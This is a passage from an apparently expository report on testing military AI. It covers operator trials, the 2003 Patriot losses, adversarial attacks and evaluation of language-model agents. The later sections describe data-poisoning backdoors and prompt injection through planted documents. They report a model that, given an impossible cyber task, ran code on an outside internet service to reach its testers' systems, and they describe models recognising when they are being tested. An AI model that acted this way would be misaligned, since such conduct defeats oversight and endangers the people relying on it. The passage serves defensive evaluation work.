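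The users should be typical soldiers with their normal training, working at the pace of real operations alongside their usual other duties. The guidebook also recommends accounting for stress, workload and fatigue. A rested engineer watching one screen will probably catch errors that a corporal at the end of a night shift would miss.

Testers then plant AI errors at known moments. The best errors to plant are ones the model has already made, such as the vehicle detector mistaking harvesters for armoured vehicles, because users will easily catch an absurd error invented for the trial. When the system controls weapons, testers should plant the errors in a simulator or with the weapons disabled.

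Planted errors should also be about as common as real ones. If an AI is wrong once in 100 decisions and a crew makes 200 decisions in a watch, a realistic watch contains two errors, so testers need 60 watches to collect 120 errors. They could collect them in six watches by planting 20 in each, but users would soon notice that the system was unreliable and check it more carefully than they would in service.

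**Briefing the users** has the same effect. Suppose a crew normally catches 10 per cent of the errors, but catches 50 per cent when the test director warns them that the AI will make some mistakes that day. In the earlier example, the measured team accuracy would be 93.2 per cent, while the crew in service would achieve 89.2. The human check would therefore look worth having when it is not. Users should still learn the system's general limits in their ordinary training, but testers should not tell them about the planted errors, or when they will come, until after the trial.

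Short trials hide the decline in users' attention. If users catch 60 per cent of errors in their first half-hour and 10 per cent after that, a half-hour trial would show the team to be 94.2 per cent accurate. Over an eight-hour watch, users would catch only about 13 per cent of errors, and the team's accuracy would fall to 89.5 per cent.

The test needs several crews because decisions made by the same crew resemble each other. If 12 crews each face 10 planted errors and the correlation within a crew is 0.2, the formula used for repeated drone flights shows that the 120 results provide as much information as about 43 independent ones. If the crews catch half of the errors, the 95 per cent confidence range runs from roughly 35 to 65 per cent, which is enough to show that they are above the break-even share of 18 per cent.

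### The Patriot losses of 2003

Patriot detects aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and launches interceptors. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The classification criteria that contributed to the first of the 2003 losses were programmed rules rather than a trained model, but Patriot crews, like the users of an AI, had to decide whether to believe a machine's classification.

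US Patriot units made 11 engagements during the invasion of Iraq, according to Hawley. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two destroyed friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, judged the missile defence a substantial success. It also counted a third friendly-fire incident, in which a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery.

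On 22 March 2003 a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The descent matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the Patriot crew's display showed one coming straight at them. The Tornado did not answer the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft, probably because its transponder had lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both airmen.

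US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense' (2004)*. The RAF board of inquiry, summarised in the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found more contributing factors. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide instead of the known Iraqi threat. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not concentrated on recognising false alarms. Much of the battery's communications equipment had yet to arrive from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic.

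The crew therefore had little independent evidence that could reveal the error. The missing reply could not confirm the computer's classification, because the classification already took it into account. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The board put the time the crew had to decide at about a minute, whereas Hawley puts it at less than 10 seconds. Testers recreating the incident would need to establish how long the crew had, since a crew with a minute can ask another unit what it sees.

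After this loss, commanders put the launchers on standby to allow a second look before firing. According to Hawley's 2017 account, radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. While searching for the nonexistent missile, its interceptor found a US Navy F/A-18.

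Central Command's investigation traced the loss to operators at two Patriot batteries, as Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the engagement, which Hawley considered unfair and attributed to hindsight. A simple prediction test might have revealed the danger. Testers would put the launchers on standby in automatic mode and ask the officer what will happen at "ready".

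### What earlier testing had missed

Hawley found that operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Software upgrades did not fully correct this, and the information did not reach training or tactics. The Army assumed that operators would make up for the errors, but no one tested whether they could. Human-factors assessments concentrated on controls, displays and questionnaires, even as the operators' job changed from controlling the system to supervising it. When tests did reveal problems with human performance, officials often called them training issues to fix later, and never fixed most of them.

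Identification equipment had a similar history. The Defense Science Board noted that the main friend-or-foe system had performed poorly in many training exercises. The Board remained "puzzled" that nobody had found enough support for a lasting fix.

The mix of targets also mattered. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, while nine ballistic missiles threatened defended areas. Patriot shot down two coalition aircraft, or about 1 per 20,500 sorties, but those two made up 18 per cent of the 11 engagements. The risk per encounter was higher than 1 in 20,500, because many sorties never came near a battery. A trial consisting mainly of missile attacks would give crews very few chances to fire on friendly aircraft by mistake.

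The inquiries recommended changes affecting both equipment and people. The Defense Science Board wanted better identification equipment, a shared picture of air traffic and more operator control over Patriot's main actions. The RAF board asked for research into how the Tornado's transponder could fail, and the commander who reviewed its findings also recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of failure. Hawley's team asked the Army to rethink what it automated and to develop more expert crews.

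### Testing the improved system

The Army then tested new Patriot software and a new coordination centre meant to give the battalion a better picture of the air battle. From autumn 2005 to summer 2006, Hawley's team of human-factors evaluators watched the test unit complete its training sessions without reaching its performance objectives. Test planners then rewrote events to work around the crews' weaknesses. Hawley calls this a "hollow test", the Government Accountability Office's term for a test that meets the requirement to hold one but adds little knowledge about the system.

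Even in this test, attacks on friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were still too frequent. The Army's evaluators concluded that operators needed more training to use the software than the existing standard provided. But the evaluators could not order the training commands to respond, whereas a programme manager has to produce a plan for correcting faulty equipment. The request to release the software mostly left out the human problems.

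According to Hawley's 2017 account, Patriot crews now have more oversight and learn to question the system's classifications, but their training is not much longer. Similar incidents still occurred in tests of later upgrades, particularly when events did not follow the script. Hawley gives no rates for these incidents, and he is not a neutral observer because he had warned the Army about automatic operation in 1992. The Defense Science Board separately called for more operator control, which supports part of his argument.

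Neither the inquiries nor the Army's test can show how much of the problem came from the software and how much from the training. A controlled experiment could, if testers randomly assigned crews to the old or new software and to standard or extended training, then gave every crew the same planted errors.

Such an experiment needs many crews. Suppose testers want to detect an improvement from 30 to 50 per cent in the share of planted errors that crews catch. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance level, they need about 90 independent errors in each of the two groups. With 10 errors per crew and a correlation of 0.2 between results within a crew, that means about 26 crews per group, or 52 altogether. Testing every crew on both versions of the software would reduce the number, as long as half the crews started with the new version. Extended training is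 harder to compare in this way, because a crew cannot unlearn it before the second trial.

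## Testing against deliberate attack and deception

The Tornado resembled a missile by accident. An enemy would try to cause such errors on purpose and would keep using whatever worked.

A model's accuracy in ordinary conditions is an average over situations in their usual proportions, and an opponent can change those proportions. The earlier detector found 95 per cent of vehicles overall but only 20 per cent in fog, and an enemy would have to wait for fog. If the detector were instead weak against one pattern of camouflage netting, the enemy could cover every vehicle with it and reduce recall to 20 per cent without touching the model. Tests with natural variation don't rule this out, because that variation isn't chosen to exploit the detector's weaknesses. If the developer retrains the model on the netting, the enemy can try another pattern.

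Laboratory attacks can overstate a system's vulnerability, because researchers may have advantages that an enemy lacks. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks with complete control over the data and access to the model's inner workings.

### Types of attack

The Department of Defense manual on AI requires live-fire testing to include data poisoning, evasion, interrogation and extraction. The table adds physical deception and attacks through suppliers.

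| Attack | What the opponent does | Possible result for the drone | What testers can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Alters the data used to train, validate or test a model | The detector learns to ignore one type of vehicle | Whether data checks find changes that testers have planted |
| Evasion | Presents inputs designed to produce a wrong answer | The detector misses a vehicle in plain view | Recall with and without the attack |
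| Interrogation | Queries the model and studies its answers | The enemy learns which conditions defeat the detector | How much a given number of queries reveals |
| Extraction | Recovers the model or its training data | The enemy builds a copy to practise on | How closely the copy matches the original |
| Camouflage and decoys | Hides real targets and imitates them elsewhere | The crew fires at dummies | Real vehicles missed and decoys marked |
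| Supply-chain attack | Tampers with software, hardware or a model before delivery | The drone runs an altered parameter file | Whether checks of origin and integrity find a planted change |

The manual's glossary defines interrogation as querying an AI system for information, and extraction as using AI to retrieve information from data. Both definitions also cover ordinary use, so a test plan should state what the attacker is trying to learn or copy.

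The definition of poisoning is more useful because it includes validation and test data. An attacker who altered the test images could hide a fault instead of creating one. Poisoning can also install a backdoor, which leaves the model working normally until a chosen trigger appears. An accuracy test on 10,000 images without the trigger will not reveal the backdoor.

Decoys can waste munitions even when the detector finds every real tank. Suppose it marks all 10 real tanks in an area and all 30 dummies, and the crew cannot tell them apart. If the crew has 10 munitions and fires each at a different mark, it will hit 2.5 real tanks on average. Testers therefore need to include decoys in the trial and count the munitions wasted as well as the tanks found.

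### The order of work

The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), also known as DoW Manual 5000.103, sets out a detailed procedure for testing against cyber attacks. It took effect on 25 February 2026, applies to all the department's systems, including early prototypes, and requires repeated testing and fixing throughout a system's life. AI has one row in its table of things an opponent might attack, which lists poisoned training data and model parameters, altered analytics and model extraction for planners to consider. The row does not mention evasion or camouflage, so testers of the drone have to combine the cyber procedure with the requirements of the AI manual.

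A combined programme could run as follows:

1. **Describe the opponent.** Testers use intelligence reports to establish what the enemy wants, what it can do and what access it has. With white-box access, an attacker knows the model's internal details. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the results. An enemy who captures a working drone may move from the second position to the first.
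2. **List the points of attack.** Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, marks eight on a diagram of a typical military AI system. They include the scenes where developers collect training data, the sensors, the database, the model and the live feed into it.
3. **Rank them by their effect on the mission.** Under the cyber manual, attackers, defenders, operators and design engineers work through possible attacks in a wargame. The results guide the tests but must not limit them.
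4. **Test the components.** The contractor starts, with government observers present. Before attacking, testers measure normal performance and may search for signs of an earlier intrusion. They use a cyber range, an isolated network built for such tests, when an attack could damage a live system.
5. **Test the whole system with its defences and users.** The cyber manual calls for representative operators, maintainers and defenders where practicable.
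6. **Fix and retest.** Testers repeat the successful attack, try variations on it and run regression tests. They must finish verifying the fixes before the last readiness review for operational testing.

The manual also forbids testers from leaving out a component or changing the plan to avoid a failure they know will occur.

Component and system tests can give very different results. Suppose a pattern painted on a truck makes the detector miss it in 90 per cent of test frames. On the drone, software that combines several frames loses the truck in half of those cases, and the operator watching the video overlooks it in 60 per cent of the cases where the software loses it. The attack then succeeds 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 27 per cent of the time. Testing only the model would overestimate this danger and miss attacks on other parts of the system. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution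 of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian, who manages DARPA's research on the subject, said that earlier work was "overly focused on the model" and neglected sensors, data links and the rest of the system.

### People, tools and stored attacks

A red team is a group of testers who act as an adversary and try to make the system fail. Testers can also use software that generates attacks automatically, or run a standing suite, a fixed collection of attacks, on every version of the system.

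| | Human red team | Automated attack tool | Standing test suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | High for every event | High to build or adapt, then mostly computing time | Low per run, plus regular additions |
| Coverage | Few attempts, but can combine methods and exploit surprises | Many variations on the methods its builders included | Known attacks only |
| Repeatability | Low; another team may try other things | High if testers record the settings and random seeds | Very high |
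| Best use | New systems and major changes | Searching widely between events | Checking that old weaknesses have not returned |

Human teams are hard to assemble because the work needs two kinds of expertise. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), a paper from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, treats AI red-teaming as a specialised form of cyber red-teaming. But according to *AI Integrity* (2026), which proposes government-led attacks on AI companies, traditional cyber teams typically lack expertise in machine learning. Machine-learning specialists may not know how a hostile state operates. *AI Integrity* leaves open how a red team could test for poisoning of the very large datasets used in a model's first stage of training. This gap also affects military programmes that build on a model someone else has pretrained.

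*RedPhys* (2026) used an automated tool to run 12 attacks on 13 models that interpret images of physical scenes, and tried three defences that process the input before the model receives it. None of the defences gave general protection, and neither did using a larger model. Some attacks that did not tailor each image, which is slow, worked almost as well as those that did, so a wide search need not be slow. The experiments used vision-language models on set tasks, so the results may not apply to a small detector on a drone.

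A standing suite of attacks goes out of date when developers train on it, and its results can then overstate the improvement in a system's resistance. Suppose 100 stored attack images defeat version 1 of a detector 80 times. The developer adds them to the training data, and they defeat version 2 only 5 times. A new search against version 2 then produces 100 images, of which 70 defeat it. The suite's result improved by 75 points, but resistance to a new attack improved by only 10. Testers should keep the suite for regression tests and run a new search on each important version.

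### What a failed attack shows

Failing to find a successful attack in testing is much weaker evidence than a run of successful missions. In the earlier calculation, 299 missions without a failure demonstrated 99 per cent reliability, provided they represented the missions the system would fly. But 299 failed attacks by a red team do not represent an enemy's future attacks, because the enemy may have more time, better access or a method the team never considered.

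The value of the report depends on how likely the team was to find a weakness if there was one. Suppose evaluators initially think there is an even chance that the drone has a serious weakness, and the red team would find it 30 per cent of the time. If the team finds nothing, the probability that the weakness exists falls only to

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) = 41 per cent

With a team that would find it 90 per cent of the time, the same report brings the probability down to 9 per cent.

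Testers can plant known weaknesses to estimate how likely a team is to find real ones. If the team finds 3 of 10, its detection rate is about 30 per cent, but the sample is so small that the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 7 to 65 per cent. Planted weaknesses may also be easier to find than real ones, so the true rate could be lower.

A record of the testers' effort helps others judge the result. The cyber manual requires reports to cover the exact configuration, the attack techniques, the limits on the test, any departures from the plan and what the defences detected. Reports must also list any "white cards", which exercise controllers use to tell participants to assume that something has happened, such as a successful break-in. For an AI model, the record should add the team's skills and working days, its access to the model, the number of queries, the computing power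 used and any near misses. "Four specialists with full access failed in 30 days" is far more informative than "no vulnerabilities found", but it still applies only to the version they attacked.

### DARPA's battlefield exercises

Bastian's DARPA programme, SABER, aims to move these methods out of the laboratory. Its programme page, DARPA's *SABER*, describes the security risks of battlefield AI as largely unknown. The 24-month programme is planned as four months of preparation, nine months of attacks on a self-driving ground vehicle, nine months of attacks on an autonomous drone, and a short final stage. Each nine-month exercise includes four experiments, the first to set a baseline.

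The red team combines physical objects, attacks on AI models, cyber attacks and electronic warfare, such as interference with radio signals. An attack counts only if it affects the AI, so breaking into a command post is outside the programme. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that each experiment lasts at least seven days and that the team will work with different levels of access. The team must also handle several sensors at once, since a pattern that fools an ordinary camera may not fool a thermal one. The programme excludes generative AI.

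Bastian's slides give the red team's score as

R = 1 / (a × P + b × T + c × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, converted to a common scale. The weights a, b and c add up to 1. A higher R means a more effective team. The planned increases over the baseline are 10, 20 and 40 per cent.

If a vehicle that normally averages 10 metres per second slows to 6 under attack, P is 0.6. With T at 0.5, C at 0.4 and equal weights, R is 2. Suppose the team later halves the time, which lowers T to 0.25, and cuts C to 0.22, but the vehicle still averages 6 metres per second. R rises to 2.8, which meets the 40 per cent goal without additional damage. A cheaper attack is a danger because more opponents can afford it, but a commander would need to see P, T and C separately to know what had changed.

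The programme's results are harder to find than its design because the programme is classified Secret and DARPA must approve any publication. In February 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems to take part, but a contract is not evidence that the method works. According to the FAQ, the red team will share its findings, but strengthening the target systems is outside the programme's scope, so the owners of the vehicle and the drone will have to organise fixes and retesting themselves.

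### What Congress requires

The U.S. Congress called for wider rules in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), part of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, enacted on 18 December 2025. The section gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to put in place a cybersecurity policy for all the department's AI. The policy must set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring, and address threats such as model tampering, model extraction, supply-chain attacks and the manipulation of language models through their inputs. The section also required a review of existing practice, with a report to Congress by 31 August. The Pentagon could build on the *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025), which it had issued five months before the act.

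*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires a security framework for contractors, which the Pentagon must then write into its purchasing rules. The framework covers training data, model parameters and the software used to evaluate a model, with the strictest protection for the most capable AI. Congress required a progress update within the same 180 days but set no deadline for the framework itself.

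Public accounts do not show whether the Pentagon met these deadlines. In their July analysis, *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) list 16 June as the deadline for the Section 1513 update but do not report whether Congress received it. *Binders won't stop bullets*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, notes only that the date has passed. The policy and the report under Section 1512 are equally hard to trace.

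Section 1513 tells the Pentagon to build the framework on existing schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which checks contractors' security, but that scheme is also changing. The Pentagon suspended its second phase on 13 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* that officials were still studying industry's comments in September. Section 1513 also requires the department to weigh security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. Basumallik and colleagues cite a January memorandum in which the Secretary wrote that "speed wins", and they expect the department to favour speed.

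Section 1507 of the act requires the Secretary to provide a certification to Congress before eliminating certain red teams that support operational testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

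## Testing language models and AI agents

The Department of Defense manual on operational testing of AI does not cover generative AI, which the Pentagon now offers to its entire workforce. Generative AI includes large language models, which produce text in response to written instructions (prompts). Many AI agents are language models connected to software tools that let them take actions such as searching a database or booking a convoy.

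The general rules for operational testing still apply to these systems, but the exclusion leaves testers without AI-specific procedures for applying them, such as for deciding which data to withhold and what to measure. The White House and Congress have both ordered work that could fill this gap. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Secretary of War and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. Officials review the methods before any publication and may classify parts, so some test teams may never see the full set. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* separately requires a team to develop a standard framework for assessing models.

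### Use ahead of the procedures

In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). In its AI strategy of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) ordered CDAO to make the latest models available to users within 30 days of public release. Meeting this deadline is to be a primary criterion in future purchases. One of the strategy's seven lead projects, GenAI.mil, offers such models to three million military and civilian staff. Another develops agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it.

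The US also used language models in that year's campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury. Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) gives this figure and a total of 13,000 strikes in 38 days. Neither figure measures how many targets were wrong or separates Claude's contribution from that of Maven's other software and its analysts.

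A system that generates a thousand targets a day produces one every 86 seconds. If properly checking each target took 30 minutes, a day's targets would take 500 hours to check, which would require 42 analysts working 12-hour shifts. A test of such a system therefore has to cover the reviewers and their workload as well as the model.

On 1 May, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the military use of Claude, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies to put their AI on its classified networks.

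### The argument over speed

The Department of War expects military AI to be a race for the foreseeable future. It holds that commercial models improve so fast that troops should not have to use one that is months old. The Secretary concluded that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The department's strategy lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" that officials must remove, and it creates a board that can waive requirements not set by law. Much of the evidence would instead come from field experiments, with feedback from users within days.

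The argument has some merit, because delay can also do harm. Suppose a headquarters asks an assistant 1,000 questions a day, and the old model gets 10 per cent of them wrong and the new one 6 per cent. Each day of further testing then results in 40 avoidable errors, and a 60-day test results in 2,400. If the questions concern leave rules and travel claims, where people can correct most errors easily, a long test may do more harm than good. If they concern targets, one rare fault in the new model could outweigh all the errors it avoids. The calculation also assumes that the new model is better at this particular work, which nobody knows without testing it.

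Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the old barriers deserved removal, but they object that the Pentagon has not expanded its capacity to evaluate models to match. They write that the department missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its lead projects and has not publicly reported the projects' status. They also expect rushed evaluation to defeat its purpose, because troops will bypass a tool if nobody has identified how it fails.

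Kane and Chaudhry's criticism of Memorandum 11 is less accurate. They say it mandates deployment within a month and names no office responsible for assurance. The public text calls for frontier models "without delay" but contains no 30-day deadline, which comes from the January strategy. The White House also made assurance one of the memorandum's four pillars and told named officials to produce the standard test methods. Their criticism about funding is better supported, since the planned AI test range depends on Congress funding it. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) likewise describes the memorandum as a shift from "cautious governance first" to "speed of adoption first".

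In May 2026 a House subcommittee proposed writing the 30-day aim into law. Section 1512 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would have CDAO set up an Artificial Intelligence Model Rapid Deployment Framework. (Section 1512 of the previous year's act covers cybersecurity.) The framework would cover central platforms serving many parts of the department, but not a model inside a single weapon or mission system. It would include attacks by testers, supply-chain checks and a registry of each model's versions and performance. CDAO would measure how long deployment takes and report to Congress every year on progress towards 30 days. The text sets no minimum for how well a model must perform.

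The framework would have to comply with all applicable test rules, but the Pentagon's AI test manual does not apply to language models, so this requirement offers less protection than it appears to. The next section of the bill, 1513, might matter more. It would give the Secretary a year to write policy for AI that influences decisions on the use of force, with testing in proportion to the risk. The House passed the bill on 22 July, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), but a subcommittee's text can change before a bill becomes law.

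### What changes at each layer

The four layers still apply to a language model, but each of them needs different tests from the vehicle detector's.

| Layer | Vehicle detector | Language model or agent | What testers have to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | One task, with answers that are right or wrong | Countless tasks, with free-text answers that vary between runs | Tests for each important use; graders; repeated runs |
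| Systems integration | A parameter file that stays the same until someone replaces it | Often a service on the supplier's computers, with instructions, documents and tools around it | Control over versions; tests of the whole configuration |
| Human-systems integration | Marks on a video picture | Fluent text that may mix true and false claims | Checks on whether users trace claims to their sources |
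| Operational | Errors in separate images | Errors that carry over from one step to the next | Scores for complete tasks |

Language models have no fixed task, so an overall score is hard to interpret. A model may summarise a long report well but miscount the vehicles in it. Testers therefore have to approve a model for particular uses, as they approved the detector for particular terrain.

Small changes in wording can alter a model's answer. If an officer asks "Is the bridge at the river crossing usable?", the model might leave out the bridge's weight limit, but mention it when asked "Can our tanks cross the river?" Testers can write several versions of each question and count how often the model answers all of them acceptably. A model might average 88 per cent over five versions but answer every version acceptably for only 70 per cent of the questions. For the other 30 per cent, at least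 one wording leads to an unacceptable answer.

Unlike most detectors, a language model can respond differently to the same input because it usually picks each next word partly at random. The same model can therefore answer the same question correctly one time and incorrectly the next.

Suppliers may also change a hosted model or its hidden instructions without changing the name users see. Under Memorandum 11, agencies must ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". A test team can cite this requirement when asking for a contract clause that fixes the version, requires notice of changes and keeps the old version available for comparison.

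Testers would also benefit from knowing how a model has misbehaved elsewhere, because they could base new tests on each reported incident. Under the Senate bill that Vincent describes, companies with AI deals worth at least $100 million would have to tell the Pentagon about past evasions of safeguards and unprompted autonomous actions. They would also have to report new conduct of this kind within seven days of finding it material.

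### Errors over many steps

An agent that plans a resupply convoy might read the order, look up fuel stocks, choose a route, check the bridges on it and request trucks. If it takes n steps, each of which succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. With 99 per cent success per step and 20 steps, that is

0.99²⁰ = 0.818, or about 82 per cent

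| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

The agent would need a success rate of 99.74 per cent per step to complete 95 per cent of 20-step tasks. If the agent or its user corrects half of the errors before they cause harm, the error rate per step falls from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent and 90 per cent of the tasks succeed.

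Errors at different steps are rarely independent. Suppose the agent misreads the order in 5 per cent of tasks and gets a fifth of the steps in those tasks wrong, but makes no errors in the others. Its success rate per step is again 99 per cent, but it succeeds in about 95 per cent of tasks, rather than the 82 per cent expected if errors were independent. One error can also make the next more likely, as when an agent records litres of fuel as gallons and bases the rest of its plan on the wrong figure. Testers should therefore run complete tasks and score the results, and use the records of individual steps to find where failures began.

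### A workable method

A brigade headquarters might want an assistant that reads the night's reports and drafts the morning intelligence summary. Memorandum 11 calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. For this assistant, reliable could mean that it drafts an accurate summary every time, and robust could mean that it copes with garbled or false reports. Steerable could mean that it keeps to the commander's priorities, and controllable could mean that the staff can see what it is doing and stop it.

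**Tasks and answers.** Testers begin with real staff work, such as 300 past nights of message traffic, including some quiet nights and some confused ones. For each night, two intelligence officers list the facts that a good summary must contain and the mistakes that would make it dangerous. A summary with 11 of 12 required facts and one invented enemy position should fail, although a simple count of facts would give it 92 per cent.

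**Graders.** Experts cannot read every draft, so testers often use a second language model as a grader. They have to check it against the experts first. Suppose experts judge 160 of 200 drafts acceptable and 40 unacceptable. The grader passes 156 of the 160 good drafts but also 16 of the 40 bad ones, perhaps because they are well written. It agrees with the experts 90 per cent of the time, yet it passes 86 per cent of the drafts when only 80 per cent deserve it. Testers can correct for this:

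True share = (share passed − b) / (a − b)

Here a is the share of good drafts that the grader passes (0.975), and b is the share of bad drafts that it passes (0.40). The result is (0.86 − 0.40) / (0.975 − 0.40) = 0.80. The correction works only while a and b stay the same, so if a new model writes in a different style, testers need to compare the grader with the experts again.

**Repeated runs.** Repeated runs can distinguish between two assistants that both produce acceptable drafts 90 per cent of the time. One might always succeed on 90 nights out of 100 and always fail on the other ten, while the other has a 90 per cent chance of success on every run. If each assistant drafts every night's report five times, the first will succeed all five times on 90 nights and the second on only about 59. Users can learn which nights the first assistant fails on, such as those with many reports in a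 foreign language, but they have to check everything the second one writes.

**Planted false documents.** An enemy may feed false reports into the message traffic. Testers can add one to each of 50 nights of messages, such as a forged message that a destroyed bridge is open, and count how often the assistant repeats the claim without pointing out that other reports contradict it. They also need 50 nights without forgeries to count false warnings. An assistant that warns on 45 of the nights with a forgery is of little use if it also warns on 40 of the nights without one.

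A planted document can also contain instructions aimed at the model, such as to leave a certain unit out of its summary. This attack, called prompt injection, is more serious for an agent, which might follow an instruction to send a file or cancel a convoy.

**Limits on tools.** An agent under test should have only the tools its task requires. It should use dummy accounts and have no route to the open internet, and testers should keep a log that it cannot alter. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) accidentally set a model an impossible cyber task, and the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's test systems. The attempt did no damage, but it shows that testers have to secure the test itself and should check for cheating before they believe a high score.

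**Trials with users.** Fluent text encourages automation bias, and checking it properly may take most of the time that the assistant saves. Suppose an officer needs 60 minutes to write a summary alone. The assistant drafts one containing 40 claims in 5 minutes, and each claim takes a minute to check against its source. An officer who checks every claim saves 15 minutes. One who checks only five saves 50 minutes, but if two of the 40 claims are false, five random checks have only a 24 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. Testers should record how many claims officers check, and judge the summary that reaches the commander rather than the assistant's first draft.

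### The evaluation harness and military benchmarks

Testers have to do most of this work before a new model appears. If experts need three hours to prepare each of the 300 tasks, the full set takes 900 hours, or more than five months for one person. Running each task five times in each of three wordings produces 4,500 drafts, which would take experts 450 hours to read at six minutes each. If an automatic grader scores the drafts and experts check a tenth of them, the reading takes 45 hours. Testers could therefore evaluate a new model within 30 days if the tasks, answers and grader already exist, although trials with users are harder to fit into that time.

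In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, asked companies to propose an evaluation harness, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework*. A harness is software that gives tasks to a model, collects and scores the answers, and writes a report. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence took part in the project, called Mystic Depot, and companies had until 24 March to respond.

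The harness was to work with any supplier's model and support tests of agents, tests involving people and deliberate attacks. It was also to compare people and machines working together with each working alone, as a sound trial of a detector's operators does. The companies also had to propose ways of writing benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with scoring rules) for unclassified, secret and top secret work. The benchmarks had to resist gaming and distinguish between levels of performance.

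The notice asked for performance baselines from open models, which users can download and keep. A copy on the government's own computers does not change unless someone changes it. If an unchanged copy's benchmark score rises from 70 to 78 per cent in a year, the tasks must have become easier or the grader more lenient, and testers should discount part of any similar rise in a commercial model's score.

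In August, five months after the deadline for harness proposals, Kane and Chaudhry judged that the Pentagon had still not expanded its evaluation infrastructure or staff to match its longer list of suppliers.

General benchmarks are a poor substitute for testing a model on its intended task. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, in which frontier models gave false answers to roughly 27 to 85 per cent of short factual questions and invented answers about nonexistent things up to 94 per cent of the time. HalluLens dates from April 2025, and suppliers have since replaced the models it tested. Its questions also differ from the work of an assistant that summarises documents it is given. Still, the wide range of results is a reason not to assume that a model that does well on one kind of question will do well on another.

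Wargames can test advice that has no answer key. Vincent mentions research in which models acting as military decision-makers tended to escalate rapidly and favour pre-emptive strikes under time pressure. A team could test a particular model for this by writing two versions of a crisis that differ only in the time allowed. Suppose the model recommends a strike in 18 of 30 runs when it has ten minutes and in 9 of 30 when it has a day. If the time allowed made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance in only about one in 50 such tests.

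That result would still concern a single crisis. Thirty runs of one story measure the model's randomness, not the variety of real crises, so the team would learn more from running 30 different stories a few times each. It would also need experienced officers to play the same crises, because a strike may sometimes be the right advice. The model may also treat the exercise as fiction.

### When a model recognises a test

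Evaluation awareness is an AI system's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. A vehicle detector has no such ability, but a language model can pick up clues in the text. Military exercises contain many such clues, including messages headed "EXERCISE", fictional countries and mailboxes with no old mail.

The latest models often notice that they may be being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports on tests of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96 per cent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend).

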